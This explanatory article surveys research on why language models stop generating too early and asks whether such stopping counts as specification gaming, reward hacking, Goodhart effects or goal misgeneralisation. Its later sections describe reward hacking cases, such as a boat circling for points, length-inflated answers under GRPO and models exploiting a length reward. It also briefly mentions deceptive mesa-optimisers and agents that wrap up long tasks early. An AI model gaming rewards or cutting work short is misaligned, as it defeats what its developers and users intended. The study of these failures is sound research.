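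An article has no single correct continuation, so it is also hard to tell whether the content was correct up to the stop. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to write 4,000 words or more, its texts scored 85.3 out of 100 for quality, with GPT-4o itself judging them under instructions to ignore length. But the texts were much too short, scoring only 5.6 for length on a scale that drops to zero when a text is a third of the requested length or less.

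A short article can also be complete, with an introduction and a conclusion. The lookup-table decoder wrote the first part of a long answer and left out the rest, whereas a language model may condense the whole article, starting with the first paragraph. In that case, the shortening begins before the model has taken many steps. Total word counts don't distinguish between these two explanations, but comparing the article with an outline would, because a cut-off would remove the last sections and condensing would shorten all of them.

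Bai and colleagues also developed AgentWrite, a method for getting the models to write longer texts. The model plans the text with a word count for each paragraph, then writes one paragraph per request, with everything written so far in the prompt. GPT-4o produced up to about 20,000 words this way. On requests for 4,000 words or more, its length score rose from 5.6 to 86.8, and its quality score rose slightly, to 87.5.

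GPT-4o could therefore write the later parts of a long text. A cut-off at a fixed position in the context is also unlikely, because the later paragraphs begin thousands of tokens into it. A limit on the length of each answer remains possible. AgentWrite is not equivalent to blocking EOS, though, because each new request tells the model what to write next.

The researchers then used AgentWrite to create 6,000 long training examples, most of them between 2,000 and 10,000 words. Models fine-tuned on these and the ordinary chat data could write more than 10,000 words in one answer. In translation, joining short sentences into longer training examples also led to longer outputs. The training lengths matter in both cases, but it is not known whether the model applies the limit by counting its steps.

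### Image captions

Vision-language models, which write text about images, often produce captions of about ten words. *The Devil is in the EOS* attributes this to a bias towards EOS that the models learn from short training captions. Its experiments use PaliGemma and two versions of BLIP-2, one with the language network OPT and the other with T5, all fine-tuned on COCO, a dataset of photographs with short captions.

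To reduce the bias, the researchers let each model write a caption, then trained the model to make EOS less likely at the point where the caption had ended. They repeated this until the captions reached 60 tokens. This training doesn't reward good content, so any useful detail has to come from what the model had already learned. For comparison, they also blocked EOS during generation in the original models.

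The table shows the results on a set of images with detailed reference captions. The content score measures how well the objects, attributes and relations in a caption match the references. GPT-4 rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Version | Words | Content | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | Original | 9.6 | 38.9 | 3.12 |
| | EOS blocked | 35.8 | 46.7 | 2.05 |
| | Retrained | 28.7 | 46.3 | 2.87 |
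| BLIP-2 T5 | Original | 9.6 | 37.3 | 3.13 |
| | EOS blocked | 30.4 | 40.9 | 1.33 |
| | Retrained | 34.1 | 46.5 | 3.27 |
| PaliGemma | Original | 10.1 | 39.8 | 3.59 |
| | EOS blocked | 32.8 | 43.1 | 1.89 |
| | Retrained | 21.1 | 48.1 | 3.25 |

Blocking EOS improved the content score but made the captions much less coherent. The models mostly strung several short captions together. For a photograph of two children hugging, PaliGemma described the scene twice, the second time in capital letters. The retrained models instead worked new details, such as the lights on a house, into a single caption.

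This differs from the lookup-table task, where the model stopped before finishing its output. A ten-word caption is a complete answer by the standards of the COCO training data, and the model has no obvious way to continue one. The results fit a learned style of short captions better than a step counter, although nobody has tested these models for a counter.

Longer captions also contained more invented details. One measure, CHAIR, counts objects in the caption that the reference captions don't mention. On COCO images, retraining changed the scores as follows:

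| Model | Words | Reference objects mentioned | CHAIR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | 11.6 → 34.3 | 48.6% → 60.8% | 2.5 → 6.2 |
| BLIP-2 T5 | 10.1 → 43.6 | 43.8% → 60.8% | 2.4 → 7.3 |
| PaliGemma | 10.3 → 23.4 | 54.9% → 57.9% | 3.8 → 4.3 |

CHAIR exaggerates the problem because it also counts objects that are in the picture but missing from COCO's short reference captions. A second measure, which uses an object detector as well as reference captions, also got worse for all three models. But much of the added text was accurate enough to be useful. A search system using PaliGemma's captions to find the right picture among similar street scenes succeeded 58.6% of the time, up from 26.6%.

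In the experiments, training for too long led to more invented details and more repetition. Making EOS less likely can bring out knowledge the model already has, but it doesn't make the model stop when it runs out of accurate things to add.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models can give shorter answers when they have more positions to fill, because EOS also serves as padding. If a training example has 1,024 positions and a 200-token answer, EOS fills the remaining 824, and all of them count towards the training loss.

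According to *Rainbow Padding*, a common decoding method makes this worse because it first fills in the positions where the model is most confident. Those are often at the far end, so EOS appears there before the model has written the answer, and then spreads backwards. In the paper's example, the model LLaDA wrote a recursive factorial function correctly when given 128 positions, but when given 1,024 it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with EOS.

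A step-based cut-off would not depend on how much empty space follows the answer. The two faults are related in that both kinds of model learn to associate EOS with certain positions, but the diffusion models often stopped before writing any useful content. Lowering the probability of EOS during generation wasn't a reliable fix, because the model could then continue past the natural end of its answer and solve the same problem several times.

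The researchers' remedy keeps one EOS at the end of the answer and fills the remaining positions with a repeating cycle of different padding tokens. They fine-tuned LLaDA's base model on the same 500,000 examples with different kinds of padding and tested it with 1,024 positions. MATH contains competition mathematics, GSM8K contains school word problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks. The scores are percentages:

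| Padding | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOS | 0.9 | 40.2 | 20.7 |
| One separate token | 21.9 | 15.9 | 39.0 |
| Cycle of 3 tokens | 33.3 | 58.3 | 37.8 |
| Cycle of 7 tokens | 34.3 | 79.6 | 40.2 |
| Cycle of 20 tokens | 36.2 | 76.5 | 36.0 |

With a cycle of seven padding tokens, the average answer on MATH rose from 1.4 to 286 tokens. Using one separate padding token removed the double meaning of EOS but lowered the GSM8K score further, so the double meaning is only part of the problem. Any single padding token that is very likely at late positions can fill them too early. In the seven-token cycle, no token had a probability above 20% when generation began.

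The remedy also worked on models already trained to follow instructions. After about six GPU hours of further training, LLaDA's GSM8K score rose from 3.0% to 72.7%. The controlled comparison on the base model changed only the padding, so it is strong evidence that padding, rather than a learned step count, caused the early endings.

### Making a reasoning model think for longer

A reasoning model ends its reasoning with an end-of-thinking token and the answer that follows with EOS. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model is kept from ending its reasoning so soon. They made their model, s1-32B, by fine-tuning an open model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. Whenever s1-32B was about to end its reasoning, they could block the end-of-thinking token and add the word "Wait". They called this method budget forcing, and it can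 also cut reasoning short.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, budget forcing raised the score from 50.0% to 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers. The score stopped improving after about six blocked attempts to stop, and blocking too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

In a separate experiment, the researchers blocked the token twice and varied the text they added. They also tested the model on 500 competition problems (MATH500) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

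| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Blocked, nothing added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Blocked, "Hmm" added | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Blocked, "Wait" added | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

With blocking alone, the model got 14 more MATH500 problems and five more science questions wrong. If a step-based cut-off had interrupted good reasoning, blocking alone should have helped. The small gains came from adding a word that prompted the model to check its work.

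In one published example, a model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and is about to stop. After the word "Wait" is added to its reasoning, it rereads the question and finds all three. The model had already reached a wrong answer when it was about to stop, so this was a content error and not a length error.

Other results from Muennighoff and colleagues are evidence against a general tendency to stop too soon. They sampled answers repeatedly until the reasoning was shorter than a set limit, and accuracy fell as they raised that limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. They suggest that short reasoning often comes from a model that found the right approach immediately, while long reasoning often contains mistakes and backtracking. The model also couldn't reliably keep to a token limit stated in the prompt, even after being trained to, so it probably doesn't keep a precise token count,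 though a rough one could still affect when it stops.

Later work gives mixed support for adding more reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" less likely in a small reasoning model shortened its answers to MATH500 problems by about 1,000 tokens, with little loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the s1 results, where adding "Wait" did not improve performance on MATH500.

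*UniT* (2026) applied budget forcing to a model that creates and edits images in rounds. When the model tried to finish early, the researchers blocked EOS and added an instruction to edit the image. The training examples averaged 3.6 rounds, and the test runs averaged 4.7. The model could therefore continue for more rounds than was typical in training, but these averages don't show whether any run exceeded the longest training example.

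### Shorter reasoning on harder puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported a different kind of early stop. They gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, this takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, so eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023.

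As the puzzles got larger, the models first wrote more reasoning. Near the size at which their accuracy fell to almost zero, they began to write less, although most were well below their token limits. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fixed cut-off on reasoning length doesn't predict this pattern, because it would make the length level off on harder puzzles, not fall below what the same model wrote for easier ones.

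#### Did the models stop to save space?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models had shortened their answers because the lists of moves were too long. He cited another user's test in which a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the full 12-disk solution, but most models failed before they reached nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen took this to mean that the models misjudged how much room they had.

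He also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. His tests were preliminary and had few trials, but they show that the models could produce the algorithm. The algorithm is well known and probably common in their training data, and producing it is a different task from carrying out hundreds of moves without an error.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made wrong moves long before their answers ended. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. With ten, it usually came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help, and neither did removing random sampling from one of them, DeepSeek-R1. A longer answer would not have corrected these errors.

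#### Testing shorter answers

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still began to fail at about eight disks, so long answers can't be the only reason for the failures.

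They also warn against relying on total token counts. In their test, a mistake ended the attempt, so an early mistake produced a low total. The number of tokens per request avoids this problem, and it also fell on puzzles that were too hard for the model. They interpret the drop as the model implicitly recognizing that the puzzle was beyond its ability, but this explanation is untested.

In a second puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. Lawsen pointed out that the original experiment included unsolvable cases, with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases but noted that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

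When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The model could therefore give a long answer when the individual moves were easy to find. This is hard to reconcile with a general limit on output length.

The failures on these puzzles mostly have a different cause from the lookup-table decoder's early endings, because the moves are already wrong. Why the reasoning becomes shorter is still unknown. Blocking the end-of-thinking token on the hardest puzzles would show whether the models could benefit from more reasoning, although the s1 results suggest that blocking alone may not help.

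### Agents near their context limit

Agents are models that carry out long tasks by using tools over many steps. Their instructions, tool results and earlier outputs must all fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Anthropic reports in an engineering post on long-running applications that some models start wrapping up their work too early as they approach their own estimate of this limit, a behavior informally called "context anxiety".

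Anthropic's post compares two ways of freeing space in the context window. Compaction replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues. A reset clears the whole context and starts a new agent with notes on the state of the work. According to the post, a reset addresses early wrap-up, which can persist after compaction. If that is right, the amount of text in the window may not be the only trigger, because compaction also shortens the text. The summary might still indicate that the agent has been working for a long time. But a reset changes several things at once, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

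*Lost in Context*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that leading reasoning models sometimes fail on problems they can solve. It attributes this partly to poor estimates of how many tokens a task will need. Suppose an agent has 50,000 tokens left and needs 30,000 to finish. If it estimates that it needs 80,000, it may stop early even though its count of the remaining tokens is correct.

An agent that stops based on its estimate of the available space would resemble a step-counting decoder in that something other than completing the task triggers the ending. But its limit would come from that estimate rather than from the longest output in training, which makes it closer to the headline-writing network that counted down to a requested length. Rewards that penalise long outputs during training could also teach an agent to finish early.

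Researchers could separate some of these explanations by changing only the number of tokens an agent is told it has left and keeping the rest of its text the same. If the agent starts wrapping up earlier when that number is lower, it is using an estimate of the remaining space; otherwise, a learned task length or something in the content is more likely. Blocking EOS would come too late, because the agent starts taking shortcuts and summarising well before its final token. Researchers would have to intervene when the wrap-up begins, and any instruction to keep working could itself improve the result, as "Wait" did in the s1 experiment.

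## Is early stopping a form of metric gaming?

Dubois and colleagues inferred that their decoder decides when to stop by counting its steps, and added that this rule "can be thought of as a metric hacking", since it is always correct during training. They didn't spell out the argument, but it can be reconstructed. They wanted a decoder that stops when its content is complete, at any length. No training set covers every length, so they had to use the score on chains of up to four tables as a proxy for this ability. The decoder got a perfect score without the ability, by using a stopping rule that fails on longer chains.

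The "metric" in this argument has to be a score at the trained lengths. Exact match on longer chains exposes the counter at once.

Whether early stopping is gaming depends on the definition. Researchers have proposed several, mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

### Specification gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game got rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and circled to hit the same blocks repeatedly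 instead of finishing the race.

In both cases, the behaviour was already wrong during training, when it was being rewarded. Anyone watching could see that the red block was not on top of the blue one. The lookup-table decoder, at the trained lengths, earned the score only when it had also produced the complete output that the researchers wanted.

The model also gained no score by counting steps, because stopping at a learned count and stopping when the chain is complete produce identical outputs on short chains. The boat, by contrast, earned more reward by circling than by racing. Counting may have been easier to learn, just as flipping a block is easier than stacking it, but nobody has measured this.

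A good reply to these objections is that Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. On that view, the limit of four tables is a faulty part of the specification, because the researchers also cared about longer chains. The counter then satisfies the literal specification but misses the intended outcome, as the definition requires.

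The reply is consistent with the definition, but it extends the term to almost every failure on unfamiliar data, since one can nearly always blame the choice of training examples. Four of the nine researchers behind the definition later worked on *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which uses "specification gaming" more narrowly, for cases where the feedback is wrong and the best-scoring behaviour is therefore undesirable. If the feedback is correct but fits more than one rule, the paper calls the resulting problem goal misgeneralisation. No lookup-table example showed a wrong ending, so the decoder's early stops are not specification gaming by this standard.

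Some other early stops would be metric gaming, because the training data contain wrong endings. Examples include trimmed documents with EOS at the cut and short answers to requests for long articles. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a faulty objective and faulty generalisation can occur together, so a large model could learn from wrong endings and also learn the wrong rule from correct ones.

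### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical definition. They compare policies, meaning complete ways of behaving, by a proxy reward $J_1$ that the designers measure and a true reward $J_2$ that they care about. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

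In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. The robot then earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. Ties don't count as hacking, because a proxy that ranks two policies equally doesn't reverse the true reward's ordering of them.

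For the lookup task, we can take the proxy to be exact match on chains of one to four tables, and the true reward to be the average of that score and the score on chains of five to nine. The third decoder below is a hypothetical one that follows the completion rule but makes occasional mistakes.

| Decoder | 1–4 tables (proxy) | 5–9 tables | Average (true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
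| Cut-off at step 6 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Completion rule with rare mistakes | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The completion rule and the cut-off rule tie on the proxy, the score on short chains, so a decoder that learns one instead of the other has not hacked the metric in this sense. But the proxy ranks the cut-off rule above the decoder that makes rare mistakes, even though that decoder is far better overall. The proxy is therefore hackable, because it reverses the true order of these two.

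Nearly every imperfect metric is hackable, so calling a metric hackable is a weak criticism. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose their actions at random, some change of policy will raise one reward and lower the other unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

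Evidence of hacking would be a reversal during training. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern from earlier experiments, in which the true and proxy rewards rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. A decoder that fit this pattern would learn to end long chains correctly, then lose that ability as its score on short ones improved. Vasylenko and colleagues saw language models get better and then worse at handling long texts as training went on, but they didn't measure stopping. Nobody has published a curve showing how well the lookup-table decoders stop on long chains over the course of training.

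*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to an ordinary baseline policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the baseline does. In the paper's traffic example, the baseline is typical human driving. If the baseline for early stopping is an untrained decoder, learning the cut-off rule isn't hacking, because the trained decoder does far better on short chains and no worse on long ones.

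### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper distinguishes four variants, three of which fit the step counter poorly.

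Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a team that picks basketball players by height alone and gets some tall people who play badly. The score on short chains has no such errors, since every output it counts as correct is correct. Causal and adversarial Goodhart have no counterpart in the decoder's training. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the system, as when a teacher changes the grades and makes them useless as a measure of learning. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, as in the (possibly invented) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

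Extremal Goodhart is a closer match. It occurs when selecting for a proxy pushes a system into a region where the proxy's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant treat out-of-sample prediction in machine learning as a form of it. One cause they describe is a simplified model that is accurate only within the observed range, such as a low-degree polynomial fitted where the higher terms are still small. The step counter is similar because it predicts the ending well up to step 6 and badly afterwards.

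But in extremal Goodhart, optimisation itself moves the system into the range where the metric fails. Training never moved the decoder towards longer chains. The researchers supplied those afterwards, and a decoder that had learned the same rule would have failed on them however weakly they had optimised its score. Pressure on the metric therefore didn't cause the relationship between step number and completion to fail outside the trained lengths.

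### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that fits early stopping better. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If developers judge the models only by their held-out score, the choice among them is arbitrary, even when one would work as intended outside that distribution.

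They contrast this with structural failures, in which the best possible model for the training data has to use a misleading feature. For example, one system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried information from the doctors that was not always visible in the lesion, so ignoring them would have made the system less accurate.

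The lookup task is underspecified in this sense, because a decoder can place every EOS correctly without counting steps. The bracket strings that Newman and colleagues used are closer to the structural kind, because a model has to track length to predict their endings well. Learning EOS also made their models worse at closing brackets on longer strings, so the criticism of metric hacking is stronger there than in the lookup task, where Dubois and colleagues made it.

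D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by training the same model several times with different random seeds and giving each copy a stress test, which probes behaviour that ordinary held-out data don't cover. If a failure is caused by underspecification, the copies differ on the test, whereas a structural fault should affect them all in much the same way.

This test would be easy to run on early stopping. One could train twenty copies of a decoder on short chains, give each a chain of nine tables and record where it stops. A wide spread would suggest that chance decides which rule a copy learns. If all twenty stopped at step 8, other rules would still fit the data, but something in the network or the training method would consistently favour this one. Dubois and colleagues trained their location model ten times, but they report exact match and prefix accuracy, not the stopping step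 of each run.

### Is a stopping rule a goal?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but it fit "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" equally well.

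One experiment by Shah and colleagues is especially close to early stopping because only the episode length changed between training and testing. An agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed monsters on contact. Monsters were nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so shields were useful then. An agent trained on 25-step episodes and tested on 200-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200 steps. An agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

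They also found a case in a language model trained without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues in which it had to evaluate an expression such as "j + o − 6" and first ask for the two unknown values. When the test expression was "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The sample dialogues always contained questions before the answer, and the model followed that pattern even when there was nothing to ask. A decoder that stops around the longest training length makes a similar mistake about when to finish.

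#### Two definitions, two answers

Shah and colleagues' definition requires that, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task and its behaviour is consistent with some other task. They count a model as capable if a little tuning would get it to perform well.

Early stopping plausibly meets the content half of the first condition, since one of Newman and colleagues' SCAN Transformers got every longer command right once they blocked EOS. But blocking EOS gives the model the right length, so it doesn't test whether the model could quickly learn to stop correctly. A fairer test would be to fine-tune the model on a handful of longer outputs and test it on others of the same length.

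A decoder with a strict cut-off would fit the second condition well, since it would do exactly what a system should do if told to apply the tables until they run out or until step 6. The actual decoders often wrote a couple of extra tokens, so no single limit describes them as neatly. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task on which the model scores nearly as well as possible, and there may be no such task for a decoder with an inexact cut-off.

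Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test. They ask whether a reward-seeking agent would be more likely to produce the observed behaviour than a "device", a policy that isn't optimising anything. The CoinRun agent passes easily because it reaches the right-hand end of levels it has never seen. A stopping rule doesn't need this flexibility, since a threshold on a number inside the network would be enough. Langosco and colleagues also note that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, the setting of the lookup-table experiment.

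*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise uses the term goal misgeneralisation only when a policy competently advances a "high-level goal", and ending at step 6 hardly counts as one. But the paper separates the two kinds of failure because a more competent system may pursue the wrong goal more effectively, and that reason still applies here. A decoder that counted its steps more accurately would stop too early more reliably.

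*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the most demanding description. It concerns mesa-optimisers, trained models that search for options that score well on an objective of their own. In proxy alignment, that objective differs from the training objective but matches it well enough during training. The early-stopping experiments give no evidence of this kind of search inside a network. A GRU can emit EOS when that token scores highest without comparing possible endings against an objective.

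#### No intent required

The definitions don't require cunning, although the words "hacking" and "gaming" suggest it. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by the outcome, and Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two rewards, which could hold before anyone has trained a model. Shah and colleagues state that a model needs neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it to meet their definition. The main exceptions are adversarial Goodhart and deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser models its training objective and pursues it only as a means to something else. Dubois and colleagues don't claim that their decoder is an example of either, so one can accept or reject their label without deciding whether the decoder has intentions.

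### When the reward depends on length

Reinforcement learning gives a clearer example of metric gaming through length. Developers often train a chat model with a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that if informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may come to use length as a sign of quality. Training then produces longer answers that are no better.

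*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a case of this with Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters. The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the answer's advantage is

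$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in other answers less likely. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of chat quality, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

When the researchers rescaled the reward to counter needless length, the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average answer grew only to 1,178 tokens. They describe these gains as at least comparable to those of ordinary GRPO, so most of the extra length under ordinary GRPO was unnecessary. Ordinary GRPO also improved the answers, so gaming explains only part of what the model learned. But writing more raised the reward during training, whereas counting steps gave the lookup-table decoder no advantage over following the completion rule. Under the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues, the padding counts as hacking only if the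 longer answers are worse, for instance because they waste the reader's time.

#### Length in the loss

Length can also matter when the reward depends only on correctness. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), GRPO divides each answer's advantage evenly among its tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, a 100-token answer is penalized 0.01 per token and a 400-token answer 0.0025, so training discourages the longer one less. Among correct answers, each token of a shorter one gets a larger boost. The paper argues that much of the resulting growth in answer length comes from wrong answers getting longer, and that people have mistaken this growth for a sign that models are learning to reason.

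*Cliff* (2026) reaches the more reassuring conclusion that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct ones are already longer than the wrong ones, so a model can't gain from length alone. Because the stop probability at each position controls the length of an answer, the paper adds up the advantages of all the tokens in a group to calculate the net pressure on length. Suppose that two correct answers of 300 tokens have an advantage of +1 per token and two wrong ones of 200 tokens have −1. The total is 600 − 400 = +200, which favours longer answers. If all four had the same length, the total would be zero.

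The two papers seem to disagree because *RL in Name Only?* divides an answer's advantage by its length, while *Cliff* gives every token the full advantage. A small choice in the loss can therefore determine whether training encourages longer answers. The argument in *Cliff* also assumes that the reward tracks correctness, so it doesn't cover a reward model that favours long answers.

### What depends on the label

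If a reward is flawed, the solution is to improve it. After the researchers changed how they calculated the reward, Qwen3-8B's answers stayed at about their original length.

Scoring the same short chains differently would not help the lookup-table decoder, because any score based on the outputs will rate the completion rule and the cut-off rule equally. Testing on longer chains reveals the fault and lets developers reject a bad model, but it doesn't train the decoder. To learn the completion rule, the decoder needs either training data on which the two rules give different outputs or an architecture that makes the completion rule easier to learn.

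In CoinRun, the agents went for the coin much more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Random placement separates the two goals completely because the coin can be anywhere in a level of ordinary size. Early stopping is harder to rule out this way, since training on longer chains only raises the length at which the model might stop.

Changing the architecture avoids this limit. Csordás and colleagues found on SCAN that switching to relative positional encodings can correct the stopping rule without any change to the data. D'Amour and colleagues recommend, more generally, constraining a pipeline to favour the intended kind of solution, and their findings suggest that this need not reduce performance on familiar data.

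Another option, which Shah and colleagues suggest, is to train several models and defer to a person when they disagree. This would give a useful warning if the decoders stopped at different steps on the same long input, but not if they had all learned the same cut-off and so agreed on the wrong answer.

Misdiagnosing early stopping could also create a new problem. A developer who thinks that a model stops early because the metric favours short outputs might decide to reward longer ones. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a reward designed to encourage longer reasoning. Correct answers always earned more than wrong ones, but within each group, longer answers earned more than shorter ones. The researchers found that models could exploit this reward, which is reward hacking in the ordinary sense.
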